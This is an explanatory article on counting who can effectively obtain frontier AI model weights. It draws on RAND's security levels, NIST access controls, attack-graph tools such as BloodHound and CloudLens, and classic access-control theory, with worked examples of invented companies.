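# Counting who can actually obtain frontier model weights

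## Authorized access, effective access and what to count

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company that trained it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore keep a list of the people and programs that may read the weights. The authorized count is the length of that list. It is easy to produce, but it can be a poor guide to how many people could obtain a copy, because someone who isn't on the list may be able to add a name to it or take over the account of someone who is. The effective count is the number of identities that can get a copy of the weights, directly or through a chain of other identities and systems, so it includes those people too.

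The methods for counting who has effective access come from access-control theory, a branch of computer science, and from the security of corporate login systems. No frontier developer appears to have published such a count for its own weights. The available measurements come from other kinds of organization, so any conclusions about AI companies are inferred.

### Model weights and their copies

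Weights are the numbers a neural network multiplies by and adds, in a very long series of steps, to turn an input into an output. Training sets their values. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, studied how to protect weights and estimated that a frontier model's take up terabytes of storage. It also explained why a thief would want the weights more than anything else a developer owns. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and the weights are the product of that spending and of the data and engineering behind it. Running a finished model, by comparison, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would also need the architecture, the layout of the network, but many more engineers know it, it is small enough to memorize, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

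A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it cannot get the copy back. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the head of the RAND team described the safeguards that stop working once the weights are stolen. A developer can monitor its customers' queries for misuse, but it cannot monitor a model running on someone else's machines. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove the refusals with some further training. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

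The copy doesn't have to be exact, either. Engineers routinely compress models by storing each weight in 4 bits, and RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would accept the compressed version, since it still performs decently. Many large models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

A weight store is any place that holds a usable copy of the weights, and a developer has many. A training run saves checkpoints, which are periodic snapshots of the weights, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers load finished models to fine-tune or study them. The servers that answer customers, often in several data centers, each hold the weights in memory, and backup systems may keep further copies that nobody touches for months. RAND identifies five environments that need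 protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model on its own machines.

How well a developer knows where its weights are stored depends on how strict its security is. RAND describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL2, the company network may still contain untracked copies because a researcher has copied the weights to another server to use them. The developer either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed places, and an employee cannot simply make another copy. A developer at SL2 that counts who can reach its main store has therefore counted access to only one of an unknown number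 of copies, and RAND lists less secure additional copies among the ways attackers bypass a main security system.

### Principals, permissions and the authorized list

Computer systems give access to principals, the identities that can act in them. A principal may be a person's account or a machine identity used by software, such as a training job's service account or an AI agent's credentials. A permission lets a principal take a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading the files in one storage folder.

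Large organizations usually grant permissions to groups or roles rather than to individual principals. Every member of a group has the group's permissions, and groups can contain other groups. A role is a named bundle of permissions that goes with a job such as "training engineer". To find out who may read the weights, one therefore has to check at least two systems. The storage system records which groups may read the folder, and the company directory records who belongs to each group.

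Combining the two records gives the authorized list, which contains the principals that the organization has formally approved to read the weights. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to maintain such a list. Its account-management control, AC-2, requires the organization to specify its authorized users, the membership of each group and role, and the privileges of each account. Named staff must approve requests for new accounts, and account managers must be notified when an employee leaves or changes jobs. The organization also reviews its accounts at an interval it sets. Under a related control, AC-6(7), it checks at another interval it sets whether the holders of each role still need the role's privileges, and removes those they don't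 need.

In practice, an access review is a clerical job in which a manager or system owner receives a list of entries, confirms or revokes each one, and signs. Done properly, it catches engineers who have moved to another team and contractors whose projects have ended. RAND would go further at SL3, making every permission lapse unless someone renews it so that nobody keeps access permanently. But even a diligent reviewer checks only the entries on the list and never considers people who are missing from it.

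### Why the list is incomplete

Suppose a developer has a group called "weight readers" with twelve members, and only this group may read the main weight store. Dana works in corporate IT. She is not a member and has no permissions on the store. Her job is to maintain groups in the company directory, so she can add members to any of them, including this one. She can get the weights by adding her own account to the group and then reading the files as any other member would. Afterwards she can remove herself from the group.

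A review on an ordinary day finds twelve entries, all justified. The authorized count is twelve, but the effective count is at least thirteen. The effective count rises again if a help-desk worker can reset Dana's password, because that worker can then log in as Dana and do whatever Dana can do.

NIST's controls cover people like Dana. AC-6(1) treats setting access permissions as a security function that only explicitly authorized staff should perform, and AC-2(7) has organizations monitor changes to privileged roles. Dana will therefore appear on a list of directory administrators, and a reviewer will correctly confirm each quarter that she needs the privilege. But the weights are on a separate list, which has its own review. Even if every entry in both reviews is correct, the organization will not learn that Dana can obtain the weights until someone joins the two lists.

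Other chains have the same form. Under what NIST calls discretionary access control, a person with access to a file may grant others access, so one approved reader can create a second without an administrator. Mandatory access control, the stricter alternative, forbids this. NIST also warns in AC-6(8) that a program running with higher privileges than its user may indirectly give the user those privileges. For example, an engineer with no right to read the weights may be allowed to submit a job that runs the engineer's own code under a service account that can read them. RAND's "sensitive interactions" accordingly cover direct access to the weights, any code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security.

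SpecterOps' *(Why) IAM demands an #AttackGraph First Approach* (2025) makes the general argument from the attacker's side. (IAM, or identity and access management, is the work of managing accounts and permissions.) A company that asks for its administrators gets a list of names, but an attacker looks for the shortest route to anyone who can act as one. SpecterOps sells software that traces such routes, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and the post offers no measurements. The argument doesn't depend on them, though, because Dana's two steps follow from the permissions alone.

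The chain breaks if every change to the "weight readers" group needs a second person's approval. Dana then cannot add herself alone, so she belongs in a count of pairs, not individuals. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the requirement. Whether a permission lets one identity take over another's access depends on such details, so anyone computing an effective count must first set edge rules, which state explicitly which permissions amount to control.

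### Choices behind the number

Two analysts could report effective counts of 15 and 1,500 for the same company without either being wrong, because they counted different things. A published count is hard to interpret, and impossible to compare with another, unless it comes with its definitions.

The analyst must first decide which copies of the weights are targets. A count that covers only the production store will miss access through the research team's server and the backups. The sound procedure is to list all weight stores, find everyone who can reach each one, and count each principal once, even if it can reach several. The analyst also has to decide which models and versions matter, since a checkpoint from the last week of training may be nearly as good as the finished model, while one from a run that has barely started is of little use to a thief. If the model is deployed on-premises,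 the analyst must also decide whether to count the customer's own administrators. They work for another company, but if they can copy the weights off the machines they run, it is hard to see a reason to leave them out.

Then there is the meaning of access. At least three kinds are in play:

- Reading means that the principal can obtain the bytes of the weights.
- Querying means that it can send the model an input and get an output back, as any paying customer can.
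- Administering means that it controls the store, the machines or the encryption keys, whether or not it has permission to read anything.

Query access should normally not count, because it would bring in every customer, and customers who query the model do not receive the weights. Attackers can train an imitation on a model's answers or try to reconstruct parts of the model from them. RAND treats both as threats, but limits on queries address them better than limits on staff. Administrative access should normally count, because someone who runs the storage system can usually grant themselves permission to read the weights, or copy the disk that holds them. Encryption does not remove this problem, because whoever manages the keys then matters as well.

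Permission to query a model can amount to permission to read its weights. RAND points out that a function that returns a single weight on request, harmless by itself, yields the whole model to someone who calls it often enough. At SL3, RAND would let even approved staff work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. One option is to let researchers run any code they like on a closed server but cap the output, for instance at one gigabyte per researcher per month, with perhaps 50 accounts receiving such a quota. A one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight shrinks to 250 gigabytes in 4-bit form, which one researcher would need more than twenty years to smuggle out. Fifty researchers acting together, or one attacker who controlled all fifty accounts, would need five months. RAND therefore proposes capping everyone's combined output at something like 1 percent of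 the size of the weights per year. Under that cap, all fifty people have authorized access to the model but none has effective access to a copy, at least by this route, so the effective count can be smaller than the authorized count, although it is usually larger.

Because these kinds of access allow very different things, RAND proposes separate limits on how many people have each of several kinds. Experts disagree over how high such limits should be. A single figure for "people with access to the weights" does not show which kind of access those people have.

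Counting accounts can overstate or understate the number of people with access. In AC-6(2), NIST asks administrators to do their ordinary work from an account without special privileges, so a careful administrator has at least two accounts, and may have a third for emergencies. Counting accounts would count that person two or three times. Shared accounts have the opposite effect. If four engineers know the password to an emergency account, the directory shows only one principal. NIST suggests that organizations may wish to prohibit shared accounts, partly because nobody can tell afterwards who used one. Where they exist, it calls for changing the password whenever someone leaves the group. If the password is not changed, former members should be counted too.

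Contractors should count. NIST classes contractors, guest researchers and staff on loan from elsewhere as organizational users, just like employees, but an authorized list drawn from the payroll would omit them. Suppliers are harder to count, because a developer that rents its machines from a cloud company may be unable to tell which of that company's staff could reach the disks. RAND's SL3 removes part of this problem by prohibiting third-party service access to the weights. Without such a ban, the honest approach is to report suppliers as a known omission.

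The number of people with access can also depend on when it is counted. Many companies have replaced standing privileges with just-in-time access, in which an engineer who is eligible for a role requests it and holds it for a few hours. At times the list of active readers may be empty, but eligible engineers can still get in, and can do so at will if approval is automatic. Counting only active permissions would let a company lower its count without reducing the number of people who can get in at will. A count should therefore include everyone who can activate access without another person's consent, and it should be dated.

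### Dishonest insiders and stolen identities

The same permissions give different counts depending on who the thief is. An insider starts with all her accounts, her security key, the shared passwords she knows, and a desk in the building. An outsider who has tricked an employee into revealing a password starts with one account, or possibly none if the login also requires a physical key. The insider count is therefore the number of people who could obtain a copy if they chose to, while the stolen-identity count is the number of identities that would each give an attacker a copy if captured.

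RAND's security levels make different assumptions about insiders. The threat model for SL2 excludes them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, and SL3 includes them. RAND adds that measures against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as them, and reducing the number of people with access does help against both. But a developer can also lower one of the two counts without the other, for example by requiring physical security keys, which make an account much harder to steal but don't restrict its rightful owner.

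The chance of an insider leak grows with the number of people who can read the weights. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98 percent confident that each of 50 employees with read permission won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is almost two-thirds. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident in each of them.

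The 98 percent is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. Independence is also a rough assumption, since a common grievance or a single recruiter could turn several people at once. But the exponent should still be the number of people who could leak the weights, which includes Dana. If 50 people are on the authorized list and another 50 could add themselves to it, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 87 percent on the same assumptions. A developer that uses its authorized count here will underestimate the risk.

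### People and machine identities

Machine identities belong in the count, because people could obtain the weights through software that can read them. NIST's definition of a subject, the active party in an access decision, covers processes that act on behalf of users, and AI agents fit it too. An agent adds a new principal if it has its own credentials rather than working through an engineer's account. Everyone who can give such an agent instructions may gain some use of what it can reach.

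Adding machines and people into one total is still a mistake, as an invented company shows. Its "weight readers" group has twelve human members. Two service accounts, one for training and one for serving customers, are also approved to read the weights. Three directory administrators can add members to the group, using separate administrator accounts. Four engineers, one of them in the group, know the password of a shared emergency account that controls the production store. Six engineers, two of them in the group, can change the serving system's code through an automated build pipeline, which has its own machine identity. Nobody else appears twice.

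| What is counted | People or their accounts | Machine identities |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized list | 12 people | 2 |
| Insider question: who could obtain a copy? | 22 people | does not apply |
| Stolen-identity question: which identities would give a thief a copy? | 20 accounts | 3 |

The 22 people are the twelve members, the three administrators, three other holders of the emergency password and four other engineers. There are only 20 accounts because the emergency account counts once, and because stealing an engineer's ordinary account does not reveal a password she has memorized. The machine count includes the pipeline as well as the two approved service accounts, because whoever controls the pipeline can alter the code that handles the weights.

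Service accounts don't belong in a count of potential insiders, because only people can be bribed or act on a grievance. They still matter because a thief can take them over and because people can use them to reach the weights. That second role leads to double counting, since the six engineers and the pipeline are partly the same route. A company can vet people, train them or move them to other work, but it protects a service account by narrowing its permissions, replacing its credentials often and restricting who may change the code that runs under it.

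A combined total is also easy to manipulate. The hypothetical company could merge its training and serving accounts and report one fewer machine identity. All 22 people would still have access, and anyone who compromised the merged account would gain the permissions of both original accounts.

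## Turning permissions into a graph

An analyst can find the 22 people in that invented company by hand, but a real company needs a program. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) modeled the permissions of 14 commercial organizations on Amazon's cloud. One had 582 users, 64,880 roles and more than 12 million permissions, too many for anyone to read through looking for people like Dana. The usual approach is to turn the records into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (directed edges). To find who could obtain the weights, the analyst then looks for the nodes with a path to a weight store.

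### From records to nodes and edges

The analyst starts by collecting four kinds of record. Identities come from the company directory and the cloud accounts. Resources include the weight stores and the machines, encryption keys and code repositories that someone could use to reach them. Grants show which identity has which permission on which resource. Trust relations show where one system accepts logins from another, as when a cloud account admits anyone who has signed in to the company directory. Without trust relations, the graph would miss every route that crosses between systems. For that reason, software that builds these graphs has been expanding to cover more systems. In 2026 SpecterOps extended the commercial edition of its program, BloodHound, to the login service Okta, the code-hosting service GitHub and Mac computers.

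Each identity and each resource becomes a node with a unique identifier. In *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, Andy Robbins (2025), one of BloodHound's creators, warns against using usernames, email addresses or host names as identifiers. These can repeat, and if two people share a node, the count is one too low.

The analyst then draws an edge from one node to another wherever control of the first gives control of the second. Most of the edge rules fall into six families. The table applies them to Dana's company, where the "weight readers" group and the training and serving accounts are allowed to read the main weight store. Nobody named in the table belongs to that group.

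| Family of rules | Why control passes along the edge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | A member can use the group's permissions | Each of the twelve members → "weight readers" |
| Taking on a role | Whoever may take on a role can use its permissions | Ruth → "storage operator", a role that administers the store |
| Changing a policy | Whoever decides who has a permission can take it | Dana → "weight readers" |
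| Resetting a credential | Whoever sets a new password can log in with it | Omar, on the help desk → Dana |
| Running code under another identity | The code has that identity's permissions | Priya, who submits training jobs → the training account |
| Administering a machine that holds credentials | An administrator can use the credentials on it | Lee → a server → the serving account |

An access graph contains only the permissions that the company has granted. Following the read permission back from the store leads to the group, its twelve members and the two service accounts. The graph also includes Dana's right to edit the group, but only as a fact about the group, so no path leads from her to the store. An attack graph adds the edges in the table, which create paths to the store from Ruth, Dana, Omar, Priya and Lee. The number of people with a path to the store rises from 12 to 17, though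 the company has granted no new permissions.

In the podcast episode *The State of APM*, SpecterOps contrasts access graphs, which map who can reach what, with attack graphs, which show how an attacker gains more control by moving from one identity to the next. Omar is the clearest example of that movement here, since he can reach the store only through Dana's account.

### BloodHound's rules for edges

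Every edge in BloodHound points in the direction of access or attack. In Robbins's example of group membership, the edge runs from the member to the group because the member gains the group's privileges. The group has no control over its members, so membership creates no edge in the other direction. BloodHound also draws an edge from a computer to each user logged on to it, because anyone with full control of the computer can act as those users. If a senior engineer logs on to a poorly protected machine, its administrators gain a route to everything she can do, even if they rank below her.

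Edges also have to join end to end. The first version of BloodHound had only three kinds of node (users, computers and groups) and three kinds of edge. Robbins thinks this simple design was one of the main reasons for the tool's early success, because the nodes and edges connected into long routes across many machines and accounts. A model that only pairs each person with a permission is a list, which a database table could store just as well.

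Some records belong in the graph even though nobody can use them to gain control. Robbins compares them to closed roads, which a map should show but a route planner should avoid. BloodHound calls these edges non-traversable. According to SpecterOps' documentation, an edge is traversable if someone could abuse the relationship to take control of the node at the other end. SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable* describes one non-traversable edge in Jamf, a product for managing Apple computers. A person who can write scripts there gains no control from that alone, because someone must also configure a policy that runs them.

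A count of weight access needs a different test for the last edge of a path. According to SpecterOps' *GH_CanAccess*, BloodHound treats a credential's access to a GitHub repository as non-traversable because the edge records the scope of the access, not a direct attack path. That makes sense when the concern is attackers taking over the company. But a count of weight access has to include permission to read the weights, even though that permission doesn't give control of the storage system. So every edge before the last should pass the control test, and the last should count if it lets its holder obtain a copy of the weights, whether by reading the store or by administering it.

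Many of the most important edges don't appear in any record, so the program has to infer them. Robbins's example is Bob, who holds the role of Application Administrator in Entra, Microsoft's company directory. If Bob's role covers the whole directory, he can add a new credential to any of the company's service identities and act as that identity. The records show his role, its scope and which service identities fall within that scope, but no entry links Bob directly to any of them. The program can't just follow the chain from Bob through his role, because other roles in the same position don't grant this power. BloodHound therefore stores the raw records as edges that a path can't follow, looks for the complete pattern, and adds an edge that a path can follow from Bob to each service identity that fits the pattern. Robbins calls this step post-processing.

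An edge added in this way is a prediction that the login system would let Bob do something. BloodHound does not try to reproduce how the system decides. It handles ownership similarly. An object's owner can often rewrite its permissions, but SpecterOps' *OwnsRaw* explains that some configurations block this, so BloodHound first records the ownership and then checks for a block.

Inferred edges can become too numerous. Certain errors in a company's certificate settings let one user impersonate any other user in the network, and drawing an edge for every possible impersonation could take millions of edges. BloodHound instead draws a single edge to the node that represents the whole network domain, which already has edges leading to the users. It also keeps the records behind each condensed edge, so a defender can see which setting to change. In a count of weight access, such records would let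 a second analyst check why each person was counted.

### Permissions that change permissions

Dana can change the graph itself, because she can create a membership that did not exist when the analyst collected the records. Kazdagli and colleagues handle this with two kinds of entry. A 3-tuple represents an identity's permission over something, such as (weight readers, read, main store). A 4-tuple represents an identity's permission to add a certain 3-tuple. Dana's power over the group is the 4-tuple (Dana, any user, member of, weight readers), which means she may add a 3-tuple making any user a member of weight readers.

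Two main rules then produce new entries from old ones. Under the permission-flow rule, an identity that belongs to a group, or can take on a role, gains all its 3-tuples and 4-tuples. Under the other rule, an identity in the attacker's hands can use any 4-tuple it has to add the corresponding 3-tuple. With password resets treated as another way for permissions to flow, the rules settle what Omar can obtain:

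1. Omar can reset Dana's password, so her permissions flow to him, including her 4-tuple.
2. He uses the 4-tuple to add (Omar, member of, weight readers).
3. The group's permissions flow to him, which adds (Omar, read, main store).
4. The rules produce nothing new, and the process stops.

One pass through the rules would have missed Omar, because each step depends on an entry the previous step created. Mathematicians call the end state a fixed point because applying the rules again doesn't change it. Kazdagli and colleagues found a longer such chain in one of their 14 organizations. A user could take on one role and, through it, a second. The second role could attach an administrator policy to the first, which gave the user unrestricted permissions.

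The analyst has to run this process separately for each starting identity. If everyone could use their 4-tuples at once, Dana would add the whole company to the group and the effective count would equal the number of staff. That count would correctly show who could get the weights if all their colleagues helped, but it's useless for measuring risk. Kazdagli and colleagues avoid this by letting only identities the attacker has already compromised add entries, and their program can test each user in turn.

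The process must end if the rules only add entries and the set of nodes is fixed. A company with 1,000 nodes and 20 kinds of permission can have at most 1,000 × 20 × 1,000, or 20 million, different 3-tuples, and a larger but still finite number of 4-tuples. Every pass except the last adds at least one entry, so the process can't go on forever. The order of the steps doesn't matter, because a new entry never stops a rule from applying. Two analysts with the same records and rules will therefore get the same result.

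Real systems do not always fit these conditions. Kazdagli and colleagues, for example, specify that an identity can assume only one role in each attack plan. A fixed point that ignores this restriction may show someone holding two permissions that they can never use together.

They also proved that finding the attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. In their proof, an attacker needs a set of permissions and must choose the fewest roles that together supply it. Counting the people who can obtain the weights avoids this difficulty, because it only requires checking whether each person has a route of any length.

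BloodHound usually reaches the same answer with less work. Its edge from Dana to "weight readers" represents her ability to add herself to the group, so a plain path search finds her, and Omar too, without simulating any change to the group. This works when each step requires control of only one node, but not when a step needs two permissions together.

### Why no general method exists

Computer scientists studied this problem long before cloud services existed. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could always determine if someone might come to hold a given right. They represented a computer system as a table with a row for each subject (an active party, such as a running program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. To change the table, a command first checks that certain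 rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. In their simplest example, Sam becomes the owner of a file by creating it, and as owner he can give Joe the right to read it.

A right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it, and a system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. Even ordinary sharing is a leak by this definition, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing the trusted subjects from the table before checking whether the system is safe. In Dana's company, that would mean removing the twelve approved readers and asking whether anyone who remains could still gain the right to read the store.

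Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can tell, for every access system, whether a right will leak. They showed how to build access rules that imitate any Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. Each subject represents a cell of the tape and owns the next subject along. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself, and a further right marks the machine's position and state. Each command carries out one move of the machine by deleting old rights and entering new ones. When the machine moves past the last cell represented so far, a command creates another subject. One right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether that will happen.

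The proof relies on an unlimited supply of new subjects, which no real computer has. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can always answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues showed that doing so probably takes exponential time in the worst case. This is partly because a single command can delete one right and add another, so rights don't simply accumulate as they did in Omar's case.

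They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they admitted that such systems are not very realistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard this special case is. The proof wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored.

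Harrison and colleagues noted that their theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, and that an analyst may still be able to settle the question for a particular one. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that nobody can decide safety where owners hand out access to their own files, a belief that goes further than the theorem. They give an algorithm that decides safety for one classic scheme of this type. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input multiplies the work by about eight.

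### The take-grant model

A system with few enough rules can be much easier to analyze. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, answered the negative result within months with what became known as the take-grant model. Its nodes are subjects, which can act, and objects, which cannot, and each edge carries a label listing the rights that one node has over another. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the graph:

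- Take: a subject with the "take" right over a node can copy any of that node's rights for itself.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over a node can copy any of its own rights to that node.
- Create: a subject can make a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has over another node.

Under these rules, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether a subject could ever obtain a right, meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. It does not have to try sequences of moves, because the answer depends on the shape of the starting graph. If every node is a subject, one of them can obtain a right exactly when some subject already has it and a chain of take and grant edges connects the two. Graphs that also contain passive objects need a more complicated condition, but the test still takes linear time.

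Rights can pass along the chain whichever way its edges point. Suppose Ana can grant rights to Carl but not take any from him, and Carl can read a file. Ana creates a new node, keeps the rights to take from it and grant to it, and gives Carl the right to grant to it as well. Carl then copies his right to read the file to the new node, and Ana takes that right from the node.

This works only because Carl helps. Snyder notes that the test assumes everyone cooperates fully, so an analyst who used it to count access to the weights would include nearly anyone connected to an approved reader. BloodHound has to be strict about direction because an attacker who controls an account does not need its owner's consent. Snyder also analyzed theft, in which nobody who already has the right grants it to others, though holders may be tricked into helping in another way. Snyder then showed how to calculate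 the smallest number of people who must act for someone to obtain a right. If "take" stands for control of an account, the effective count is the number of people who can get the weights when only one person has to act.

In *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, Frank and Bishop (1996) computed the model's fixed point, which contains every right that anyone could ever acquire. Removing rights doesn't affect the result, because no take-grant rule requires a right to be absent, so any removal can wait until the end. Creating nodes, which the 1976 undecidability proof relied on, doesn't cause a problem here because each subject needs to create only one. The graph therefore never needs more than about twice its original number of nodes. In the worst case, the work grows with the fourth power of that original number, so a graph with ten times as many nodes could take 10,000 times as long.

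### What practical tools give up

BloodHound and CloudLens also restrict the problem to get their answers. They use a fixed list of rules, most of which only add permissions, and apply them to a limited set of nodes. An attacker in CloudLens can create new users and storage folders, but only from a supply of placeholders that the program sets up in advance.

Rules that take access away are harder to represent in the graph. Windows networks can contain "deny" entries that override a permission, but BloodHound's standard model leaves them out because SpecterOps found them exceedingly rare across hundreds of networks. The model also leaves out firewall rules, which BloodHound's collection program can't read, and assumes that most companies do little to separate parts of their internal networks. Robbins holds that a model must cover what is common but can skip what is merely possible. That is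 reasonable for an ordinary company, but a developer that followed RAND's advice for its higher security levels would probably have more of these barriers, so its analysts should check the assumptions before relying on the count.

CloudLens covers only some of Amazon's services, because its solver runs out of memory on large problems. Kazdagli and colleagues tested it on 31 attack scenarios from Bishop Fox, a security-testing firm. CloudLens detected all 19 that involved services it models and none of the other 12. The services they left out as less common include SageMaker, which Amazon's customers use to train and run machine-learning models. An analyst counting who could obtain model weights on Amazon's cloud would have to add it.

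## Computing the number of identities that can reach the weights

Given an attack graph, the effective count has a short definition. Let P be the set of principals in the graph and W the set of weight stores. The effective count is the number of principals in P that have a directed path to at least one store in W:

effective count = |{v ∈ P : v ⇝ w for some w ∈ W}|

Here v ⇝ w means that a path leads from v to w, and the vertical bars give the number of members in the set. Each identity in P that can reach the weights adds one to the count, regardless of how many paths it has or how long they are. The formula gives the insider count if P contains only people, and the machine count if P contains only machine identities.

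### Searching backward from the weights

A simple program could take each employee in turn and follow the arrows forward to see whether they lead to a weight store. That gives the right answer but repeats a lot of work, because many employees' routes pass through the same groups and servers. It is much faster to start at the weights and work backward. The analyst reverses every edge, so that each arrow points from a node to something that can control it, and then runs a single search:

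1. Mark every weight store and put all of them in a queue.
2. Take the next node from the queue and follow its reversed edges.
3. Mark each node they lead to, unless it already has a mark, and add the newly marked nodes to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.
5. Count the marked nodes that are principals, and ignore the groups, servers and stores.

The search starts from all the stores together, so a person who can reach five copies of the weights is marked only once. Mathematicians often get the same effect by adding an artificial node, joining it to every starting point and searching from there. *Assembly in Directed Hypergraphs* (2025) applies this method to a more general kind of graph.

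The program queues each node and follows each edge at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the total number of nodes and edges. If each of the 12 million permissions in the largest configuration from Kazdagli and colleagues became one edge, a backward search would follow at most 12 million edges, while separate forward searches from all 582 users could follow about 7 billion.

The search marks accounts, so the analyst still has to work out how many people they represent. The cleanest way is to add a node for each person before the search starts, with an edge to every account she can log in to, including any shared account whose password she knows. The search then marks her if any of her accounts has a route to the weights, and she is counted only once. No edge runs from an account back to its owner, because a thief who steals one account does not gain the others. The analyst can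 therefore get the stolen-identity count from the same graph by counting marked accounts instead of marked people.

Large graphs often contain groups of nodes that can all reach one another, called strongly connected components. If six help-desk workers can reset one another's passwords, each can act as any of the others, so either all six can reach the weights or none can. The analyst can replace the group with a single node labeled "help desk (6)", which keeps every edge that led into or out of the group. The merged graph has no loops, because the nodes on any loop could all reach one another and would already have been merged. A program can then process each node after all the nodes it leads to.

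A single backward search doesn't need this step, since the marks already keep it from looping. Merging helps when a company wants to repeat the calculation for many targets, or when a person has to read the graph, because one node is easier to inspect than six nodes with thirty edges between them.

Tarjan's algorithm, the standard method, finds all such groups in linear time. Parisel (2026) used it in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* to study how the permissions of about 31,000 machine identities changed over a year on one organization's Azure cloud. Parisel also shrank the data by merging identities that had the same permissions. This would help here too, because two service accounts with identical permissions can reach the same stores, but the permissions have to match down to the individual resource. Parisel compared only the roles and the level at which they applied,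 so two accounts that could each read a whole subscription (a separately managed section of a customer's cloud) were merged even if they read different subscriptions. That suits a study of privilege levels, but in a count of weight access it could merge an account that can read the weights with one that can't.

### An example with 900 employees

Consider an invented developer with 900 employees. Its authorized list contains twelve researchers, who all belong to one approved group, and three machine identities, which train, serve and evaluate the models. Other routes to the weights run through the following people:

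- Four directory administrators can edit the approved group.
- Six help-desk workers can reset those administrators' credentials.
- Sixty engineers can change the code that a build pipeline runs, and the pipeline acts through the serving identity.
- Eighty-five people can submit jobs to a scheduler, which runs their code under the training identity. They include all twelve listed researchers and 20 of the 60 pipeline engineers.

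Nobody else is on more than one route. The search starts from the store and marks the approved group and the three listed machine identities, which can read the store directly. It then marks the twelve researchers and the four administrators, who can reach the group, and the pipeline and the scheduler, which can reach the serving and training identities. Finally, it marks the help-desk workers, the pipeline engineers and any job submitters not yet marked. In this example, nobody can take over these people's accounts, so the search ends there.

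| Route | People on the route | People not counted in a row above |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the approved group | 12 | 12 |
| Can edit the group | 4 | 4 |
| Can reset an editor's credentials | 6 | 6 |
| Can change the pipeline's code | 60 | 60 |
| Can submit jobs to the scheduler | 85 | 53 |
| Total | 167 | 135 |

Adding up the routes gives 167, but this counts 32 people twice: the twelve researchers and the 20 engineers who can also submit jobs. The correct count is 135 people and five machine identities (the three on the authorized list, the pipeline and the scheduler). The authorized list has twelve people. If the 20 engineers used one account for the pipeline and another for their jobs, the search would mark 155 personal accounts, but the number of people would still be 135.

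Of the 123 people not on the list, only ten have a route through the company directory. The other 113 write code or submit jobs, which few reviewers would think of as access to the weights. The result therefore depends heavily on two edge rules. The scheduler's edge is right only if people can submit any code they choose and get the output back. If the scheduler accepted only a fixed set of approved programs, the analyst would have to check whether any of them could copy the weights.

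### Steps that need two permissions

Suppose the developer encrypts its weight store. Usable weights then require one permission to copy the files and another to decrypt them with a key. The approved group and the three listed machine identities have both permissions, so the 135 people who work through them can still obtain the weights. Nine storage administrators can copy the files but have no route to the key. If the graph gives each of them an ordinary edge to the store, the search wrongly includes all nine and reports 144 people instead of 135.

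The mistake arises because a search can enter a node through any one of its ordinary edges. AND/OR graphs handle joint conditions by adding AND nodes, which a search can enter only after reaching all of their inputs. It can still enter an OR node through any one input. In the example, "has usable weights" is an AND node with two inputs, "can copy the files" and "can use the key". Both inputs are OR nodes because several groups and identities can supply each of them.

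A directed hypergraph expresses the same thing without special nodes. *Finding (s,d)-Hypernetworks in F-Hypergraphs is NP-Hard* (2022) defines each of its edges as leading from one set of nodes, the tail, to another set, the head, whereas an ordinary edge has one node at each end. The encryption rule becomes a hyperedge whose tail contains "can copy the files" and "can use the key" and whose head contains "has usable weights".

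To test one person, the program searches forward from her node. It keeps a counter for each hyperedge, starting at the number of nodes in the hyperedge's tail. Whenever the search reaches a node, the program subtracts one from the counter of every hyperedge with that node in its tail. When a hyperedge's counter reaches zero, the person has everything that step requires, and the search moves on to its head. For a storage administrator, the counter on the encryption rule drops from two to one and stays there.

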